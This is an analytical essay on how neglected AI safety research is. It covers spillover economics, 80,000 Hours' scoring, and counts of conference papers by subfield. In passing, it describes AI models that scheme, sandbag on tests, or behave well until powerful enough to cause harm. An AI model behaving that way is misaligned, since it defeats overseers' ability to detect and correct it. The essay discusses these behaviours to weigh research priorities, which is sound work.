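A free software library is roughly a case where ρ is zero. Suppose a library lets every safety researcher run twice as many experiments. The next person to join also runs twice as many, but because the whole field has done twice as much, returns have diminished and each experiment adds half as much as before. The library makes everyone better off, but these two effects cancel, so the value of one more researcher stays the same.

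Open-weight models are closer to the case where ρ is negative, since hiring more interpretability researchers achieves little if they have no models to study. If ρ is −1, one more researcher is worth 9% of the naive figure when M is a tenth of D, and 91% when M is ten times D. The same may be true of formal methods, since better proof techniques would make it more valuable for a safety researcher to write a specification worth proving.

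*When causes multiply*, a forum post on how to fund causes of this kind, covers the case where ρ is zero. It finds that funders should divide money in proportion to each input's output elasticity, the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. The elasticity is α for direct work and 1 − α for mainstream work. If α is 10% but direct work makes up only 1% of the total, an extra unit of direct work is worth 11 times as much as an extra unit of mainstream work. More mainstream work widens that gap because it lowers the value of the next mainstream researcher without changing the value of the next safety researcher.

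Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, AI and workers are substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and cheaper AI raises the demand for labour. Where this dividing line falls also depends on how the combined input of AI and workers feeds into the final result. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets σ between workers and AI at 2, so ρ is one half, but more AI still raises wages unless physical capital strongly complements the two together.

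The same is true of research. If progress rises as E^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, the dividing line moves from ρ = 0 to ρ = θ. With square-root returns, for example, mainstream work would raise the value of one more safety researcher whenever ρ was below one half, including cases where the two kinds of work are moderately good substitutes. The logarithm is the limiting case as θ approaches zero, so people who assume logarithmic returns are also making a pessimistic assumption about spillovers.

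Nobody seems to have estimated ρ for safety and mainstream research. A similar attempt elsewhere is discouraging, because the answer reversed when one input was measured differently. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI developers can substitute researchers' labour for computing power. When the input was computing power itself, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes. When the input was the number of near-frontier experiments, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. In safety research, ρ probably varies a lot between work on an agent's everyday conduct and the study of its internals.

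### Knowledge as a multiplier

Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, model spillovers as something that makes each researcher more productive. Field i produces new innovations at the rate

n_i = s_i η_i χ_i, where χ_i = q_1^(ω_i1) × q_2^(ω_i2) × …

Here s_i is the number of researchers in field i, η_i is the part of their productivity that doesn't depend on spillovers, and each q is the knowledge stock of one field, including field i itself. The exponents ω show how heavily field i draws on each stock and add up to 1. If safety research drew on machine learning with an exponent of 0.6 (an invented figure), doubling the stock of machine learning knowledge would multiply every safety researcher's output by 2^0.6, an increase of about 52%.

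That looks like a strong reason to think mainstream work makes safety researchers more valuable. But in the model new innovations are harder to build on as a field's own stock grows, and knowledge expands at the rate

growth of q_i = λ ln(n_i / q_i),

where λ sets how strongly new innovations add to the stock. Writing out the logarithm turns the multiplication into a sum:

growth of q_i = λ(ln s_i + ln η_i + ω_i1 ln q_1 + ω_i2 ln q_2 + … − ln q_i).

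The knowledge of other fields is now a separate term, so hiring 10% more safety researchers adds λ ln 1.1 to growth however advanced machine learning is. Doubling machine learning knowledge adds 0.6λ ln 2, regardless of the number of safety researchers.

The answer depends on how research results improve safety. If each new result removes a fixed amount of risk, the 52% counts in full, and mainstream work has made the next researcher more valuable. If the benefit instead depends on the percentage by which safety knowledge grows, as it does with logarithmic returns, the next researcher is worth the same as before. The first assumption seems more natural for work such as finding and fixing separate flaws in deployed systems.

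Liu and Ma also consider a version in which one field's usefulness to another rises or falls as its stock grows. In that version, their measure of the gains from moving researchers between fields is only approximate, and holds only near a path of steady growth. Machine learning has not grown steadily in recent years, so it is doubtful that a fixed exponent suits it.

The direction of the flow has better support. Liu and Ma used more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities to map which technologies cite which. They found that innovation in a field responded to earlier innovation in the fields it drew on, but not in the fields that drew on it. They also conclude that a country receiving much of its knowledge from abroad should put less of its own research into technologies, such as semiconductors, that many others build on. AI safety is in a similar position, which suggests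 that a large spillover may matter more for which projects safety funders choose than for whether they fund safety at all.

### Does the solvability score correct the undercount?

80,000 Hours leaves indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and relies on the solvability score to make up for it. To see when this works, suppose a problem has had 1,000 person-years of direct effort and mainstream effort equivalent to another 9,000, and that doubling the total would solve 10% of the problem, so that k is 14.4%.

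If we count all effort, one more person-year solves 14.4%/10,000, or 0.00144%, of the problem. If we count only direct effort, a 1% increase is 10 person-years, which raises total effort by 0.1% and solves 0.0144% of the problem, or 0.00144% per person-year. The two methods give the same result because the correct solvability for direct effort is kD/(D + wM), and multiplying this by 1/D gives k/(D + wM).

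The scoring guide measures the effect of doubling effort, which introduces a small error. Doubling direct effort raises the total from 10,000 to 11,000 person-years and solves 1.38% of the problem, or 0.00138% per person-year. Doubling the total adds 10,000 person-years and solves 10%, or 0.001% per person-year. The gap between the two results can be at most 44%, about a third of a point, so 80,000 Hours is right that the two methods give "roughly the same answer" when the scorer uses one boundary throughout.

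However, the scorer has to know that doubling direct effort would solve 1.4% of this problem, not 10%. For problems that need new techniques, 80,000 Hours says people usually assign the score by judgement, ideally after asking experts. One of its rules of thumb is to look for a good track record in a related area, such as medical research. But that track record reflects all medical research. Anyone who applies the gain from doubling all of it to the few institutes working on the causes of ageing will rate ageing research far too highly. Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns likewise concerns doublings of a field's total resources.

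The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose the field that supplies the figure had a direct share of s₀ and the field that receives it has a direct share of s. The borrowed solvability is ks₀, while the correct one is ks, so the estimate is off by a factor of

s₀ / s.

In the worked example, s is 0.1. Using a figure from a field whose researchers all count (s₀ = 1) makes one more person-year look ten times too valuable, an error of 2 points. Using a figure from a field that also got a tenth of its effective effort directly would cause no error. The choice of boundary changed the measured return to a doubling of chip research by about 60%, so borrowed figures can differ noticeably even when everyone agrees on how much progress was made.

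Loose wording makes this mistake easier to make. 80,000 Hours first defines solvability by a doubling of "the resources dedicated to solving this problem" and later by a doubling of direct effort. The two are nearly the same for a field with few outside contributors. An expert on ageing or AI safety who is asked about doubling "the field" could reasonably take it to mean either.

### Reading returns off the past

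A scorer could use the field's own history instead of borrowing from elsewhere, but undercounting mainstream work would distort that history too. Suppose direct effort on a problem has risen from 50 units to 5,000, which is 6.6 doublings. If mainstream researchers had contributed 5,000 weighted units before that rise and none since, total effort has only grown from 5,050 to 10,000, or just under one doubling.

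Say that the problem became 20% solved over this period. Counting direct effort alone, each doubling solved 3%. Counting everything, a doubling solves about 20%. The two counts also give very different values for one more unit of direct effort:

| Direct effort so far | Counting direct effort only | Counting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 0.087% | 0.0058% |
| 5,000 units | 0.00087% | 0.0029% |

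The narrow count, which leaves out mainstream work, overstates the value of one more unit fifteenfold at the beginning and understates it by a factor of more than three at the end, with the crossover at about 870 units. The early doublings of direct effort look unproductive because they added little to the total (going from 50 to 100 units raised it by 1%). Anyone who projects that record forward will underestimate the next doubling, which would raise the total by 50%.

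The example is extreme because mainstream effort stays constant in it. If the stock of mainstream effort had grown from 1,000 units to 5,000 over the same period, the total would have doubled 3.3 times. If it had grown a hundredfold, like direct effort, the narrow count would give the right number of doublings.

Oesterheld makes a more general case against inferring marginal returns from past spending. People use "neglected" in at least three senses: that extra resources would pay for promising work, that one cares about the cause much more than the rest of society does, or that few people and dollars are going to it. A donor wants to know only the first, and can't infer it from past spending without knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve. For example, one cause might be able to use little more than a million dollars, while another could use a billion.

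Funders use different curves to model diminishing returns. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375, so a tenfold rise in spending divides the value of the next dollar by 2.4, rather than by 10 as on a logarithmic curve. If safety research followed the flatter curve, mainstream effort worth ten times the direct effort would reduce the value of one more researcher to 0.41 of the value estimated from direct effort alone, compared with 0.09 on the logarithmic curve. *Against neglectedness* criticises the cause-comparison framework partly because it ignores how steeply returns fall.

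Returns may even rise at the start of a field. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, gives the examples of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, problems that almost nobody seems to work on. Someone who takes up such a cause has no earlier research to build on and no experienced colleagues, and probably has to found an organisation and persuade people to care. A commenter on the post quotes Oesterheld's view that in most causes the first $10,000 probably goes on organising, setting priorities, or projects that later turn out to be poor choices. saulius also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks that returns follow an S-curve and that people working on AI had already done much of the set-up work by 2020.

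On an S-curve, mainstream work can raise the value of one more safety researcher even if the two are perfect substitutes. Suppose the fraction of a problem solved is

E² / (E² + 1,000²),

which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and reaches one half at 1,000 units. With 100 units of direct effort and nothing else, one more unit solves about 0.02% of the problem. Mainstream work worth 400 units brings the total to 500, where one more unit solves 0.064%, over three times as much. Mainstream work worth 4,900 units brings the total to 5,000, where one more unit solves only 0.0015%. Technical AI safety as a whole has probably passed the early stage, given its thousands of person-years of direct work, but a new research direction within it might not have.

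### Are other causes any different?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but replied that most causes have similar spillovers, so they are a reason to rank AI safety lower only if it receives more outside help than other causes do. Another commenter thought it would be odd to say that animal welfare isn't neglected just because a huge number of academics study animals.

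The formulas support Todd. If mainstream and direct work are substitutes, each cause's naive return is multiplied by its direct share. When every cause has a share of one half, all the returns halve and the ranking stays the same. Two causes swap places only if the ratio between their shares is larger than the ratio between their naive returns, and in the opposite direction. For example, a cause that looks ten times better than another would fall behind it only if its direct share were less than a tenth as large.

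Todd also expected the effect to be bigger for causes that look very small. Suppose two equally tractable causes have had 100 and 10,000 units of direct effort, and each has received another 1,000 units from outside. The first is a hundred times more neglected if we count only direct effort, a difference of 4 points. If we count all effort, the totals are 1,100 and 11,000, so the first is only ten times more neglected, a difference of 2 points. 80,000 Hours would have been reasonably confident in a 4-point lead, but would consider a 2-point lead close. Todd therefore thought AI safety would look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research, the even smaller field that studies which problems matter most.

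Leech agreed that uniform spillovers would leave the ranking unchanged, but thought the absolute level still mattered because people planning safety work need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. So do funders deciding how far to expand the field. If past mainstream effort is worth as much as the 3,500 person-years of direct effort, doubling direct effort raises the total by only half. A funder who expected that doubling to solve 10% of the problem would solve 5.8%, and would have to triple direct effort to reach 10%.

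Future effort also matters when the work has a deadline. If the aim is to solve as much of the problem as possible before dangerous AI arrives, the value of an extra person-year today is k divided by the stock on that date, rather than by today's stock. A total of 7,000 person-years growing by 21% a year reaches about 18,000 in five years, which divides the value calculated from today's stock by 2.6. Growth of 40% a year divides it by 5.4. 80,000 Hours has no general method for allowing for this, but suggests considering how resources are likely to change as well as their current level. A safety researcher can also respond by choosing problems that newcomers are unlikely to take up.

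## Which safety problems does mainstream research leave alone, and will that change?

Newcomers to AI safety have so far favoured some problems much more than others. The 2026 classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS shows roughly which ones, because the language model that identified 2,328 safety papers also assigned each to one of 17 subfields. *Whose Safety?* sorted 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences, including those three, into similar subfields.

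| Subfield | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain what happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
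| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could help with cyberattacks and the like | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watch for problems while a model is running | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when several AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
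| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 21 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 | 6 |
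| Model organisms | Train models to misbehave, in order to study them | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Study how AI could contribute to biological disasters | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 | 1 |

(*Whose Safety?* also has two subfields for other kinds of evaluation and auditing, with 104 papers between them.)

The four largest subfields contain 73% of the papers at the three conferences. Scheming, control and model organisms together have 48 papers, or 2%. The ten-conference count is just as lopsided, but it is not an independent check, because both projects used DeepSeek models and counted many of the same papers.

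Assigning each paper one main subfield also makes rare subfields look rarer. Anthropic trained a model organism with a hidden objective and asked teams to find the objective, but a classifier could reasonably have filed the study under interpretability or auditing. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) treats model organisms as a topic within red-teaming, which has 57 times as many papers as model organisms at the three conferences.

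Much of the rarer work appears outside conferences. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) draws on all kinds of public information, though it mostly captures problems that people can already write a paper about. Its website lists 13 papers on testing for deception, 7 on scheming and 9 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These add up to at most 29 papers in one annual review, compared with 14 on scheming and deception in six years of conferences. That is still a small literature. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years elsewhere. Apollo specialises in scheming, so conference counts are likely to miss much of its field.

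### What broader counts add

We learn less about these gaps from a total that uses a broader definition of safety. For example, the leading topics in ETO's broad count include fairness, explainable machine learning and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on).

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Its safety category covers robustness, verification and similar topics. *Whose Safety?* reclassified 1,882 of those safety papers under a definition centred on highly capable systems, and only 27% still counted as safety. It classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

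About 16% of all the papers that the two projects could match, including those on ethics and explainability, met the narrower definition. If that 16% has the same mix of subjects as the rest of the ten-conference safety literature, one or two in every thousand papers in the broad collection deal with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biorisk.

The ten-conference data include 1,778 papers on fairness, or 127 for each paper on scheming and deception. People worried about losing control of AI would consider most of that work irrelevant. But *Whose Safety?* argues that the narrow definition of safety wrongly excludes serious harm. Only 8 of its 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. So mainstream safety research gives little attention to some harms that already happen, as well as to several that people fear.

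### Why plenty in one place does not cover scarcity in another

How much the gaps matter depends on whether one line of research can substitute for another. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gave an example of each case. Debate and amplification are both ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, so if one works, neglecting the other does little harm. But an aligned system that fails on unfamiliar inputs is still dangerous, so alignment and robustness probably both need solving.

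Suppose that safety requires solving two problems, and that researchers have an 80% chance of solving the well-studied one and a 10% chance of solving the neglected one. If the chances are independent, the chance of solving both is 8%. Adding 10 percentage points to the chance of solving the well-studied problem raises the chance of solving both to 9%, while adding them to the neglected problem raises it to 16%. An average of progress on the two problems would rise by 5 points in either case, so it would not show the difference.

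Uneven progress might do harm. Leech, citing the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, notes that reward engineering, which specifies what a system should be rewarded for, also makes systems more useful. If reward engineering advances much faster than research on whether systems adopt the intended goals, companies could deploy capable systems with the wrong goals.

The subfields overlap somewhat, though. A good probe for dishonesty would help with scheming even if its designers called it interpretability. Control is partly a substitute for alignment training, because a well-aligned model needs little containment. Nobody knows how much of the 657-paper interpretability literature also helps with scheming, so we can't conclude from the 34 papers on scheming that it has received only a nineteenth as much useful work as interpretability.

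### Neglectedness by solution

Linsefors proposes a more general remedy in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, which is to ask how many people or dollars are going to a particular solution rather than to the problem as a whole. 80,000 Hours' own example of something not neglected, mass vaccination of children, is a solution rather than a problem. If charities spent the same amount on global health but ignored vaccines, global health would look just as crowded, but vaccination would be an excellent opportunity.

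Linsefors also uses nuclear war as an example. The world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to prevent it, but very little on finding ways to feed people during a nuclear winter. A commenter disputed a third example, protecting rainforests as a neglected answer to climate change, replying that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Even someone looking for neglected solutions can easily misjudge how crowded one is.

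Solutions are also more numerous than problems and harder to list, and some haven't been invented yet, as Linsefors acknowledges. One reply pointed out that a cause is just a cluster of solutions, which can be as broad or narrow as the decision requires. A person planning a career can aim at a cause for 10 or 20 years, but the best solutions within it will probably change in that time. A donor choosing between grants this year will find narrower clusters more useful.

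Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, warned that a neglected solution to a popular problem may be neglected for a good reason. The commenter was applying to a start-up that makes medical sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. The start-up has almost no competitors using that molecule, but a great many if one counts every firm selling tests.

The same question applies to each small number in the table. Researchers may avoid agent foundations because progress is difficult, in which case the low count of 27 papers is a poor reason to join them. The count for scheming is also low for reasons unrelated to its value, such as slow conferences and a lack of commercial demand. It is therefore worth finding out why others stay away from a problem before treating a low count as an opportunity.

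### Will the work get done anyway?

Some researchers expect other people to deal with the remaining problems as these become more pressing. Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued this in 2019. Shah guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further help from those focused on the long-term future. Shah argued that if AI improves gradually, it will fail in small ways before it can fail catastrophically, and researchers will fix the underlying faults. Shah gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after people noticed that AI systems were unfair.

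Commercial incentives also push companies to solve some safety problems. According to Leech, Garfinkel thinks that giving systems the right goals is a bottleneck in making them useful. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that wrecked the house to minimise dust, so its maker has to solve that problem before selling it. Another commenter on Leech's post was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics. The models often failed on unfamiliar images, so the team had to build extra models to detect anomalies and check that each scan showed the right part of the body. The commenter expected every major company deploying machine learning to face similar problems and pay to solve them.

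The record since then partly supports this view. *Whose Safety?* reports that work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models. The broader categories that include these topics rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. But there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, and agent foundations lost share because other topics grew much faster. The number of papers on agent foundations rose slightly, from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025.

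Companies also publish a good deal on safety, broadly defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for joint papers. Safety and reliability made up 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). The corporate work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Policy, governance and risks after deployment received little attention, and work on agent safety was absent despite the boom in agents.

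That last gap is surprising if commercial incentives lead companies to work on safety, because customers plainly care whether agents behave well. Companies may have been slow to respond, or may have done the work without publishing it. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that the company's review of papers affected which projects people were willing to start. If outsiders cannot read the work, it may make one company's products safer but add little to anyone else's research.

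### Where incentives may stop

Companies lose money when customers can see a failure, so they have a reason to fix it. Scheming doesn't create the same pressure, because a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm gives customers nothing to complain about before then. Fairness is therefore a reassuring precedent for visible problems but a weak one for scheming.

ceselder, in *ceselder's shortform*, makes a related point about money. Research on interpretability or scheming is unlikely to make AI more profitable than spending the same amount on making models cheaper, more capable or more engaging. Two facts about staffing and priorities fit this argument. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and at less than 1% at one of them. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of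 its mechanistic interpretability work, although a company might also do that because it had found a better approach to safety.

Catastrophes weaken the incentive further, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. Avoiding a 1% chance of that disaster would be worth $1 trillion to the world but only $10 billion to the company's shareholders. Leech similarly expects legal liability to discourage harms short of an existential catastrophe, after which nobody would be left to sue. But Shah argued in 2019 that extinction would be as bad for the people running AI institutions as for everyone else. That gives them a personal reason to be careful, though it helps only if they believe the danger is real and their competitors do not push them into taking the risk.

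In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah still expected many problems, including the difficulty of overseeing models, to appear early enough for researchers to make progress on them in advance. But Shah accepted that hidden failures are a special difficulty, because a misaligned AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. Safety methods therefore have to keep working once it reaches that point. Shah also considers good behaviour by current models weak evidence on this question, because they do not yet pose the problems that caused the worry.

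The optimists and their critics therefore disagree mostly about how many of the serious problems will give a visible warning. If more of them do, safety researchers can leave more of the work to others. Model organisms are useful partly because they create such warnings deliberately, letting people study a hidden failure before one occurs naturally. Mainstream researchers are not yet doing much of this, since so few papers on model organisms appear at the main conferences.

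### Leech's forecast six years later

In 2020 Leech thought there was a good chance that academics would do more and more safety research and eventually contribute far more than the safety community. Leech noted that leading AI researchers had voiced support and that junior academics were especially keen.

This has happened, at least by number of papers. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 26 in 2020 to 999 in 2026, and most of the 2026 papers have no known link to a safety organisation or funder. Some of those come from companies, but academics wrote most of the safety and reliability papers covered by *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. One commenter on Leech's post thought it plausible that industry would get involved and academia never would, but academics have since got involved.

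In 2023, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam made a more specific forecast in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. The student expected public interest in AI to increase academic safety research more than any other kind. One commenter expected the new academic researchers to work on stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs, and to do little on the interests of humanity as a whole, because a student could hardly publish enough on that subject to fill a dissertation. Another expected academics to like robustness and mechanistic interpretability. Both predictions match the table fairly well.

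A third commenter thought that most academic work would be irrelevant to preventing extinction, but that perhaps 0.05% would prove critical because academia is so big. At that rate, about one of the 2,328 conference papers would be critical, though nobody can check this yet. Leech was right about the quantity, but the prediction that academics would dwarf the safety community's contribution also depends on how valuable their papers are. Academics have mostly avoided the problems that safety organisations consider distinctively their own.

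### Did direct effort draw the outsiders in?

Some of the growth in academic safety research may be a result of direct effort by safety organisations rather than a spillover. These organisations may have persuaded academics to join the field, supplied their research questions or trained their students.

Some evidence supports this, especially in interpretability. In a 2025 Transformer article, Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for supervisors had pushed some language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

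Money mattered too. Federal agencies have shown limited appetite for alignment research, whereas Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Universities were among the recipients. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

But the timing suggests that products mattered at least as much. Safety organisations funded research for years before 2023, and few conference papers resulted. *Whose Safety?* counted 160 papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT gave academics a widely used system to study and the public a reason to worry. Field-building could also have taken this long to show results, because training researchers takes years, so the dates cannot show which mattered more. The two explanations also overlap, because safety teams developed the training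 method behind ChatGPT.

Companies need red-teaming and alignment training for their products, so academics might have taken up both without encouragement. Interpretability is the largest subfield despite having less obvious commercial value. Academics were already probing language models before most safety researchers arrived, but safety organisations and their funders probably contributed more to the later surge in interpretability than to the growth in red-teaming.

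The answer affects the value of one more safety researcher. If D is the stock of direct effort, M the mainstream stock and w its relevance weight, the earlier formula for substitutes treated M as fixed. Now suppose that

M = M₀ + mD,

where M₀ is the outside effort that would have happened anyway and m is the number of outside person-years that each direct person-year draws in. The marginal return to direct effort becomes

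k(1 + wm) / (D + wM).

Suppose outside work, after weighting, is worth as much as direct work. If none of it is a response to direct effort, one more safety researcher is worth half the naive figure of k/D. If half of it is a response, the researcher is worth three quarters of k/D. If all of it is, M₀ is zero, the factor 1 + wm cancels, and the researcher is worth the full k/D, so ignoring outside work gives the right answer.

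This calculation assumes that the next safety researcher will draw in as many outsiders as earlier ones did on average. That may be too many now that safety is popular. The people who first made the subject respectable may have brought in hundreds of academics, but another interpretability fellowship may mostly help students who would have joined anyway. A fellowship in control or scheming could have a larger effect, since few academics work on either.

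Papers that acknowledge a safety funder have the same problem, because some of their authors would have done the research with other money. With the rise in applications, MATS could measure its own influence by comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got in. It could track how many in each group went on to publish safety research, and on which problems.
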